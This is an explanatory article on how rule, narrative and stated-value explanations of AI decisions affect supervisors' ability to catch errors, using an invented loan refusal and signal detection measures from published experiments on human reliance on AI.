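# How the form of an explanation affects people's ability to judge AI decisions

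## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and the three forms compared

An explanation of an AI decision is a text, diagram or set of numbers that should let a person understand why an AI system reached a particular result. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems to score applicants, flag illnesses and estimate the risk of reoffending, and many of the systems are too complex for anyone to follow directly. Research in explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to produce explanations and studies how people use them. In some fields the law requires reasons for decisions. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal notices for lenders, and the first form in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a compulsory checklist of reasons that includes "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income".

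Explanations have many uses, such as debugging or auditing a model, but the concern here is how they help a person, the supervisor, who must accept or reject a decision that comes with an explanation. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe the same arrangement, in which the AI makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and a human makes the final decision from both and the facts of the case. They argue that an explanation helps here only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their clearest case is a maze. If an AI answers that a route to the exit exists and highlights it, anyone can trace the route in seconds. Without the highlighting, the person has to solve the maze or take the answer on faith.

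A loan decision is harder to verify than a maze solution, because nobody knows at the time whether the borrower will repay. Fok and Weld imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower then defaults and the other repays. If we judge by outcomes, a supervisor who followed the AI both times was right once and wrong once, even though the two cases were indistinguishable when the decisions were made. It makes more sense to judge a decision by the facts at the time. In the loan example below, a refusal is sound if the lender's policy calls for it given the true facts of the application.

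### Rules, narratives and stated values

A rule explanation is an if-then statement of the conditions that produced the decision. A reader can test each condition separately.

A narrative explanation describes in connected prose how the factors led to the decision and why they matter. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish it from description, which lists factors in sentences without linking them. Their four rules for writing one are that it should have a beginning, middle and end joined by connecting words; identify causes and effects; avoid repetitive, list-like phrasing; and use a varied vocabulary with active verbs.

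A stated-value explanation names the value or priority that the decision served. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a similar form for software agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff treats an explanation as a set of desires, beliefs and "valuings", where a valuing records that the agent prefers one option to another. In the paper's running example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen, decent free coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. When asked why it fetched its own staff card, which opens the kitchen, the agent gives its desire for kitchen coffee, its beliefs that it has a card, that a colleague's card is available and that Ann is out, and two valuings, its own card over a colleague's and kitchen coffee over shop coffee. These valuings show which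 options the agent prefers, but not why. A stated value gives the reason for the preference, such as putting saving money above good taste, and Winikoff notes that designers can add this information to the agent.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will perform well, and reliance is the observable act of following it. Because the two often rise and fall together, researchers may be tempted to measure one and report the other.

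*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, navigation aids and industrial controllers, is the standard reference for distinguishing trust from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with several factors affecting whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Another may think well of a machine but ignore it because they are very confident in their own skill. Similarly, a loan officer with two hundred files to clear before the weekend may accept every decision the system makes without trusting it.

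Lee and See are also the usual source for the idea that trust should match what the system can do, though they credit the term they use for this, calibration, to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

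A supervisor who decides case by case needs more than the right average level of trust. Knowing that an AI is right four times in five doesn't help the supervisor identify which decisions are wrong. The supervisor's trust also needs what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that it follows changes in the system's ability from one moment or function to the next. Appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, depends on specificity.

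*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases. Behavioural measures can also mislead. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more often also raises the number of correct decisions, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. The next section defines measures that separate greater compliance from better error detection.

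### Persuasive and faithful explanations

An explanation can change what a supervisor does without giving them better grounds for doing it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but accuracy did not change detectably across the explanation conditions. If anything, people relied on the predictions less as the explanations became more persuasive.

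The distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations goes back at least to *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017). In Herman's sense, a descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or patience. A persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. Cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can read it counts as persuasive. But people tend to trust models that match their expectations, so if researchers keep whichever explanations users rate highest, they risk selecting ones that share the users' mistakes about the task.

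An explanation is now commonly called "faithful" if it matches how the decision was made. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, contrast faithful explanations with "made up stories" and insist that the feeling of having understood something differs from understanding it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme, accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, provided that it follows from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make.

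But a faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. Fok and Weld point out that the complete list of numerical weights in a large linear model is faithful, but that no one could use it to check a decision. They also accept that an explanation invented after the fact can still let a person confirm the answer, much as people often reach an answer by intuition and then find a valid argument for it. For a single decision, they rank verifiability above faithfulness. That seems right for mazes, but it is less convincing when the supervisor asks about the system's own priorities, since an invented answer to that question gives the supervisor nothing to verify.

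### Form and content

If supervisors catch more errors with narratives than with rules, the prose may be helping them, or the narratives may contain facts that the rules leave out. Finding out which requires separating an explanation's form, the way it expresses reasons, from its content, the information in it.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a peak is easy to see in the graph but takes work to find in the table.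 A pure effect of form is a difference in how well people judge AI decisions when given informationally equivalent explanations in different forms.

A theorem shows how much rests on this. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who sees the features of a case, X, and the model's prediction, Ŷ, and who knows how often each pattern goes with each true state of the world. Let R be the best average score that such a reasoner can achieve. If an algorithm computes the explanation Z from X and Ŷ alone, then

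R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because it only repackages what the reasoner already has. It can still help real supervisors, who are not ideal reasoners, by directing their attention or by doing a calculation they would have skipped. The result also holds only if the reasoner has all of X, and in practice a supervisor may not. For example, a supervisor who sees an applicant's payslip but not the income figure that the AI took from it is missing part of X, so an explanation that includes the figure supplies new information.

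It is hard to change an explanation's form without also changing its content. Cedro and Martens present one credit prediction, that the applicant is a good risk, in several versions. The first is a list of contributions from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its input factors: +0.13 for the loan amount of 3,632 euros, −0.12 for the applicant's age of 22, −0.04 for renting, −0.03 for the loan's purpose (a car) and −0.03 for being female. A version in sentences repeats these numbers in order of size. The narrative version drops the numbers and adds that the loan amount pushed towards *bad* risk but the other factors outweighed it. This helps, because a reader of the list could easily take +0.13 as a point in the applicant's favour. But the narrative also describes one factor as "building on" the shift that another caused, which wrongly suggests that the model processed them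 in sequence. SHAP contributions have no sequence and are simply added together, here 0.22 towards good risk against 0.13 towards bad.

### A refused loan in three forms

In an invented example, a loan applicant's debt payments, including the new loan, come to 900 euros a month. The AI has recorded an income of 2,000 euros a month, so the payments take up 45% of it. The applicant has been in work for eight months. The AI refuses the loan, and the supervisor sees one of these explanations.

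| Form | Explanation | Information missing from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant has been in work for under a year, refuse. Both conditions hold. | The two thresholds, and the need for both conditions |
| Narrative | The applicant started work only eight months ago, and repayments take a large part of each month's pay. Because a job this new may not last, the loan could soon become impossible to repay, so the system refused it. | The exact time in work, and a reason why it matters |
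| Stated value | The system refused the loan because it puts avoiding unaffordable debt above giving access to credit. | The ranking of two aims |

All three explanations could be faithful to the same decision, but they give very different information. A supervisor can work out from the rule that this ground for refusal would no longer apply if the applicant had four more months in work, though another rule might still block the loan. The narrative doesn't give enough information to work that out, and it includes a claim about new jobs that may have played no role in the model's calculation. The stated value could be used word for word to explain thousands of other refusals.

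### The same refusal with two different faults

Now make the refusal unsound. What follows is reasoning about an invented case, a set of predictions for experiments to confirm or overturn.

**A misread income.** The payslip shows 3,000 euros a month, but the AI recorded 2,000. Debt is actually 30% of income, so the first condition is not met and the policy gives no ground for refusal. A supervisor with the payslip can detect the error from the rule by dividing debt by income. If the rule included the recorded income, the supervisor could detect it faster by comparing the two income figures. The error is much harder to detect from the narrative, since 30% of someone's pay is also "a large part" of it. The stated value reads the same whether the income is right or wrong, so it cannot reveal the error.

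Even the rule's usefulness depends on the supervisor's willingness to look at the documents. There is some evidence that people do look. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants relied heavily on the underlying evidence and often found AI explanations useful as summaries when they agreed with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, quotes a participant who "could spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations. But people given explanations followed wrong advice about as often as people given none.

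Finding an error in an explanation does not show that the decision is wrong either. If the payslip showed 2,150 euros, the AI's figure would still be wrong, but debt would be about 42% of income and the refusal would stand. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason, and warn that a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. The rule at least includes a threshold that the supervisor can check the corrected figure against.

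**A wrong priority.** This time every figure is accurate: an income of 2,000 euros, debt at 45%, and eight months in work. But the lender created this loan to bring people who have just started work into the credit system, and its policy accepts a higher risk of default to do so. The AI applied the caution that suits the lender's ordinary loans, so the refusal is unsound under the policy for this one.

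Here the rule passes every check that caught the misread income. Both conditions hold and the arithmetic is right, so a careful supervisor may come away more confident than before. The supervisor would find the fault only by asking why a loan for new workers has a condition about time in work. The narrative hints at the fault because it clearly focuses on repayment, but it doesn't show that repayment was ranked above another concern. It also sounds considerate, which may discourage the supervisor from asking. The stated value gives the ranking explicitly, so a supervisor who knows the lender's policy can compare the two and see that the order is reversed. The statement must also be faithful, because a system that attached an agreeable value to each decision afterwards would hide this fault.

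The computer scientist Ed Felten, cited by Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes people who find an algorithm too complex and want to know how it works from people who suspect an injustice. The second group may already understand how the algorithm works, but want to know how its results fit a legal or moral code. A rule helps the first group more than the second.

In this example, the errors supervisors can catch depend mostly on two pieces of content, the 40% threshold and the ranking of aims, and either could go into any of the forms. A narrative could include the recorded income, the threshold and the ranking, and so could a rule with one more line. The example therefore doesn't show that rules are inherently better for catching factual errors, or stated values for catching errors of priority. An experiment that gave all three forms the same content would show whether any advantage remains.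 For instance, supervisors might find a wrong number sooner in a short rule than in the middle of a paragraph, or a fluent paragraph might make them less inclined to look for one.

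## How experiments measure trust and error detection

In most experiments on AI explanations, participants work through a series of cases, see an AI's decision on each one, and choose whether to follow it. Different groups see different explanations, or none, and the researchers compare the results. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom saw explanations. The experiment didn't compare explanation forms, but it is a good example of how this research works, and nearly half of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use its two main measures.

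### The steps of an experiment

Researchers need a task with a known correct answer so they can tell which of the AI's decisions are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowd workers. The AI was a text classifier that got 86% of reviews right. Its explanations highlighted the words that had counted most towards "genuine" or "fake".

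Many real decisions have no fixed correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Benk and Sokol argue that experiments often turn open problems like this into narrow ones with a fixed answer. In the loan example, an experiment could test whether supervisors notice departures from the lender's policy, but not whether the policy is good.

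Participants' ability to do the task without help also matters. People who can solve every case themselves may compare the AI's answer with their own and ignore the explanation, so all explanation forms will look equally good. Those who can't do the task at all have nothing to check the explanation against. For *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) deliberately built a task that nobody could do. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The hotel reviews were nearly as hard. Participants classified about 55% of them correctly on their own, compared with 50% for guessing, and highlighting a suspicious word does little to help someone who doesn't know which words are suspicious.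 Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the results may not carry over to loan officers or doctors.

Next, the researchers decide how often the AI will be wrong. An AI that errs 5% of the time would make less than one mistake, on average, in 16 cases, which is too few to measure how well people detect errors. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose the cases so that each participant saw the AI get eight reviews right and eight wrong. This produces as much data on errors as on correct decisions, but it also makes the AI no more accurate than chance. Participants didn't know this, because the researchers described the AI only in general terms and gave no accuracy figure. As a result, someone who distrusts all AI would look more discerning than someone who reasonably assumed that the AI was good.

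Researchers then randomly assign participants to see different explanations. A clear difference between groups probably comes from what they saw, but it may be due to the content of the explanations rather than their form. Showing every form to every participant doesn't solve this, because someone who has learned the 40% debt threshold from a rule can keep using it when reading a narrative. The problem also occurs in experiments that don't compare explanations. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. In three of them, only some groups had enough information to work out the best response, and the researchers compared the groups without accounting for this.

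In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues also had each participant read a review, classify it and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and participants could then change their own. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled a participant or the participant would have made the same mistake alone. But Schemmer and colleagues note that answering first may itself reduce over-reliance or anchor people to their first answer, which they suspect is why their participants so rarely switched. A loan officer who opens a file and finds the AI's refusal already in it has no first answer, so a persuasive explanation may have more effect at work than in a two-step experiment.

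Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants after each case if they were right. Schemmer and colleagues did so only for two practice reviews, while Li and Steyvers, who wanted to study learning, did so on all 50 trials. In the group whose AI was more confident when it was right, accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. In the group whose AI was more confident when it was wrong, accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, though 44% of the group never really learned the pattern. An experiment on explanation forms that gave this much feedback would partly measure how fast people learn an AI's patterns. It would also differ from lending, where the lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

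Participants also need to know what counts as doing well, and pay is one way to show them. Schemmer and colleagues paid 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so participants lost the same amount by following bad advice as by ignoring good advice. Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues examined, at least 14 paid a flat fee, and at least 25 scored decisions by a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. Someone on a flat fee can sensibly accept all the AI's advice and finish early, but the researchers may record this as over-reliance. Only ten of the 39 gave participants in at least one group enough information to work out the best decision. Those studies date from 2018 to 2021 and practice may have improved since, but Schemmer and colleagues' participants also had no way of knowing how often the AI was wrong.

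### Trust ratings and agreement

Most of these experiments include a questionnaire, often at the end, and researchers usually measure trust there. Participants rate their agreement with several statements, and the trust score is the average of the k ratings:

T = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust by asking participants to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.89, which suggests that the four statements measure much the same thing. But each participant gave only one set of ratings for the whole experiment, so the score can't show which decisions they trusted.

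Agreement is a measure of behaviour, and researchers often report it together with switching:

agreement = cases where the final answer matches the AI's / all cases

switching = cases where the participant changes their first answer after seeing the AI's / all cases

Neither formula accounts for whether the AI was right. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people may agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer on their own.

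### Sensitivity and criterion

It is more informative to count acceptances separately for sound and unsound decisions:

H = sound decisions accepted / all sound decisions

F = unsound decisions accepted / all unsound decisions

H is the hit rate and F is the false acceptance rate. Many papers report F as "over-reliance" and 1 − H as "under-reliance". A perfect supervisor has an H of 1 and an F of 0. An explanation that makes every decision more convincing raises both H and F.

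Signal detection theory turns H and F into two other measures. It assumes that each AI decision gives the supervisor an impression of how sound it is, and that the supervisor accepts any decision that looks better than a cut-off. Sound decisions look better on average, but some unsound decisions look better than some sound ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and unsound decisions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

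d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A supervisor who can't tell sound decisions from unsound ones has a d′ of 0, however many they accept. A negative c means a supervisor leans towards accepting decisions.

These formulas have two practical weaknesses. First, z is infinite for shares of 0 and 1, and a participant who sees only eight errors may well accept all of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds half to each count and one to each total. Someone who accepts 20 out of 20 sound decisions then gets an H of 20.5/21, or about 0.98. Second, the formulas assume that impressions of sound and unsound decisions are equally spread out. If they aren't, moving the cut-off can change d′ even though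 the supervisor's ability to tell the decisions apart stays the same.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight can only be effective if people detect errors reliably. The theory distinguishes people who can't recognise an error from people who suspect one but are reluctant to report it. Better information might help the first group, while the second may need different instructions or incentives. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that use the theory to measure how well people check information that an AI has extracted.

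Langer and colleagues treat the error as the thing to detect, so they count rejecting an unsound decision as a "hit". This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a loan refusal is fair by one standard and unfair by another, accepting it raises either H or F, depending on the standard chosen. Detection is only part of oversight, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the effectiveness of oversight also depends on whether the available interventions work.

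In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups. But c was lower than in the group without help, by 0.19 among people who saw only recommendations and by 0.34 among those who also saw explanations, which means that both groups needed less evidence before they reported a theme.

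The result shows that groups with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Knowledge of the task didn't prevent this, since it predicted a higher d′ but had no effect on c. The result doesn't show that explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, because a hit in this experiment meant finding a theme that was there, not accepting a sound AI decision.

### An invented comparison of two forms

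Suppose researchers test two explanation forms on 20 sound and 20 unsound decisions. With form A, supervisors accept 18 of the sound decisions and 12 of the unsound ones. With form B, they accept 13 sound decisions and 7 unsound ones.

| Measure | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| H | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.39 |
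| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| c | −0.77 | 0 |
| Unsound share of accepted decisions | 40% | 35% |

With form A, supervisors correctly accept 18 sound decisions and correctly reject 8 unsound ones. With form B, they correctly accept 13 sound decisions and correctly reject 13 unsound ones. Supervisors are right about 26 out of 40 decisions with either form, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would find no difference between the two. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would recommend form B, because supervisors using it accept fewer unsound decisions.

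Supervisors with form A, however, have a higher d′, which means they are better at telling sound decisions from unsound ones. They still miss many errors because they accept decisions too readily. If they became as strict as the supervisors with form B and kept the same d′, they would accept about 14 sound decisions and 6 unsound ones, and their accuracy would rise to 70%. The best option might therefore be form A with a warning to be more careful.

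That advice would need much more data. If the counts came from one supervisor per form, each d′ would have a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5, so a difference of 0.26 could easily be due to chance. The criteria are also far apart, which is when the assumption of equal spread matters most.

### When errors are rare

Few organisations would use a system that is wrong half the time. Let e be the share of decisions that are unsound. For any e,

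accuracy = (1 − e)H + e(1 − F)

unsound share of accepted decisions = eF / [(1 − e)H + eF]

Now suppose the system errs 5% of the time and H and F stay the same. Of 2,000 decisions, 1,900 are sound and 100 are unsound.

| Out of 2,000 decisions | Form A | Form B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions accepted | 1,710 | 1,235 | 1,900 |
| Unsound decisions accepted | 60 | 35 | 100 |
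| Accuracy | 87.5% | 65% | 95% |
| Unsound share of accepted decisions | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5% |

Form A, which was tied before, now leads by 22.5 percentage points in accuracy because its supervisors reject fewer sound decisions and nearly all decisions are now sound. But a supervisor who accepts every decision without reading it would be even more accurate, at 95%. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure if the purpose of supervision is to catch errors.

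Which form is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Supervisors with form A catch 40 errors and reject 190 sound decisions, while those with form B catch 65 errors and reject 665 sound decisions. Form A is therefore better than accepting every decision only if accepting an error does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a sound decision. Form B is better than form A only if accepting an error does more than 19 times as much harm.

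*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general rule for where to set the cut-off. In terms of accepting and rejecting, the supervisor should reject a decision if what they see is more than β* times as likely with an unsound decision as with a sound one, where

β* = (share sound / share unsound) × (stake in sound decisions / stake in unsound decisions)

The stake in a sound decision is the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it, and the stake in an unsound decision is the benefit of rejecting it plus the harm of accepting it. With equal stakes, β* is 1 when half the decisions are unsound and 19 when 5% are. Participants who become very suspicious in an experiment where half the decisions are unsound are behaving sensibly, but the same suspicion could do more harm than good with a system that rarely errs.

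In practice, H and F probably wouldn't stay the same. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who looked for cancerous white blood cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the share in advance. They missed a smaller percentage as the share rose. If supervisors of AI behave in the same way, F will be higher with a system that errs 5% of the time than it was in the experiment, and more than 60 or 35 errors will get through. The students weren't checking AI decisions, so the size of the effect could be quite different for supervisors.

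Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform, where workers label new images mixed with others on which they receive feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the new images throughout. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the new images. The mix of practice cases in an experiment on explanations could shift participants' criterion in the same way.

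### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

H and F don't show whether the AI's advice changed anyone's mind. To find out, Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. With two possible answers, one of the two must then be right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people give up a wrong answer for good advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice:

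RAIR = cases where the participant switched to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

RSR = cases where the participant kept a correct answer / cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Someone who never changes their mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. A perfect participant would score 1 on both.

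After excluding one participant, Schemmer and colleagues had 100 people who saw only the AI's answers and 99 who also saw highlighted words.

| Result | AI's answer only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people accept good advice and didn't just make them follow the AI more, which would have reduced RSR as well. The evidence for this is weak. Their test statistic implies a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the change in RSR, so a real fall of ten points is possible. A typical participant would also have had only about four cases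 for each ratio, since there were 16 reviews and first answers were right about 55% of the time.

In the group without explanations, people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%) and to correct advice 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues also take the high RSR as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but they hardly distinguished it from correct advice and mostly kept their first answers. People given explanations switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to correct advice 39% of the time. That larger gap is a better reason for optimism than the rise in RAIR alone, though Schemmer and colleagues tested the two ratios separately and did not test the gap.

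The two ratios also determine whether a person and an AI do better together than apart. Let CA be the number of cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct, and IA the number where the first answer was correct and the advice wrong. If nothing changes in the cases where person and AI already agree, the pair beats the AI alone when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person alone when

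RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance on AI advice as appropriate only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither the group that saw explanations nor the group that didn't met that standard. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.02), but people were not significantly more accurate after advice than on their own.

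Explanations had no detectable effect on trust. However, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. An explanation that had raised trust might therefore have done as much harm as good.

### Confidence and calibration

Experiments often ask participants how confident they are in each answer. If they answer in percentages, researchers can check calibration, the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. They group answers with similar confidence and calculate

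calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. If someone is right on 70% of the answers they gave with 90% confidence, that group has a gap of 20 points. A seven-point scale like the one Schemmer and colleagues used can't give this number, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. It can show whether confidence goes up or down after advice, but even there their results are unclear. According to their text, explanations increased the gain in confidence, while their table shows a smaller gain with explanations (0.06) than without (0.19).

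Li and Steyvers used a version of the formula for confidence in the AI. At each level of the AI's stated confidence, they compared how often the AI was right with how often participants judged it right. The gap shrank with practice in all four groups. In the group with the ordinary AI, H also rose from 72% to 90% and F fell from 48% to 18%, which corresponds to d′ rising from about 0.6 to 2.2.

Calibration and sensitivity don't always improve together. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and a supervisor reports 50% confidence in every decision it makes. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which decisions are wrong.

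### Predicting the AI's next decision

Some researchers test whether people understand an AI by asking them to predict its decision in a new case, or how that decision would change if one fact were different. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on whether people can learn to predict an AI's behaviour, and associate this ability with more appropriate reliance. The link is plausible because someone who knows how an AI usually decides may also know where it tends to make mistakes. But people can be good at predicting an AI's decisions and bad at detecting its errors, or the reverse.

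In the example of the loan for people who have just started work, the AI wrongly applied the lender's ordinary caution. A supervisor who has learned the AI's rule can predict the resulting refusals perfectly. If they also believe the rule is the lender's policy, they will accept every mistaken refusal, and their prediction score and F would both be 100%.

Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment became good at identifying the AI's wrong answers without learning anything about how it judged the dots. They used its confidence to tell when an answer might be wrong, and would have struggled if it had stopped reporting it.

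A high score for predicting an AI's decisions may not show that someone understands the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who knows the task well can predict 95% of its decisions by giving the correct answer every time, but would predict none of its errors. Researchers can detect this by reporting prediction accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

In another test, people judge whether the explanation is correct. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that treats the correctness of the explanation separately from the correctness of the AI's advice. Suppose a supervisor notices that the AI misread an applicant's income and therefore rejects its loan refusal, even though the refusal is still correct. The supervisor would pass a test of checking explanations, but their H would go down.

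## Logical rules and formal specifications

The usual argument for explaining decisions with rules is that people can check them. With the rule for the refused loan, for example, a supervisor knows to check whether debt payments exceed 40% of income and whether the applicant has been in work for under a year. But a rule can fit the facts of a case and still be a poor guide to whether the decision is sound, because it may describe the model only roughly, or the model may have been using the wrong rule.

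### Where rule explanations come from

Some systems already work by rules, so their designers can display the rule that led to a decision. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors, let users ask "why" and "how" questions and see the rules behind a conclusion (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025, *ASQ-IT*). Decision trees can also be turned into rules. Each route from the top of the tree to a decision is a series of tests, and joining the tests with "and" gives a rule. A rule obtained like this is faithful, because the system used it to decide.

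Most current models contain no such rules, so researchers fit one around a single decision from the outside. A well-known method is anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has worked for eight months, spends 45% of income on debt and rents a flat. The method tries a short rule, such as "in work for under a year", and generates many invented applicants who match it but differ in other ways. It then runs the model on all of them and calculates two numbers:

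precision = matching cases that get the same decision / all matching cases tried

coverage = cases that match the rule / all cases

If the model refuses only 70% of the invented applicants, the rule is too loose, and the method adds a condition such as "debt above 40% of income". It stops when precision passes a set level, often 95%, and if several rules pass, it chooses the one with the widest coverage. Extra conditions tend to raise precision, but they make the rule longer and apply to fewer cases. Even a successful anchor is approximate, because up to 5% of matching applicants may get a different decision. That figure depends on how realistic the invented applicants are.

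Researchers can also mine rules from the data and attach them to a model's predictions. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (2018) did this for a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The method found at least one rule for 87.4% of the patients whose diabetes the model correctly predicted. Those patients matched an average of 41.7 rules each, many of them redundant, which is more than a doctor is likely to check. A mined rule can also be true of patients in general without being the model's reason for its prediction. The 87.4% covers only correct predictions, but a supervisor most needs a helpful explanation when the prediction is wrong.

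### What a supervisor has to check

To use the loan rule properly, the supervisor has to check the payslip and the employment record to see whether the applicant meets the rule's conditions. This is how the supervisor would discover a misread income.

The supervisor also has to work out whether the refusal follows from the conditions. The loan rule requires both conditions, so it doesn't justify refusing someone with heavy debts and five years in work. When an anchor's conditions are met, its conclusion holds only most of the time.

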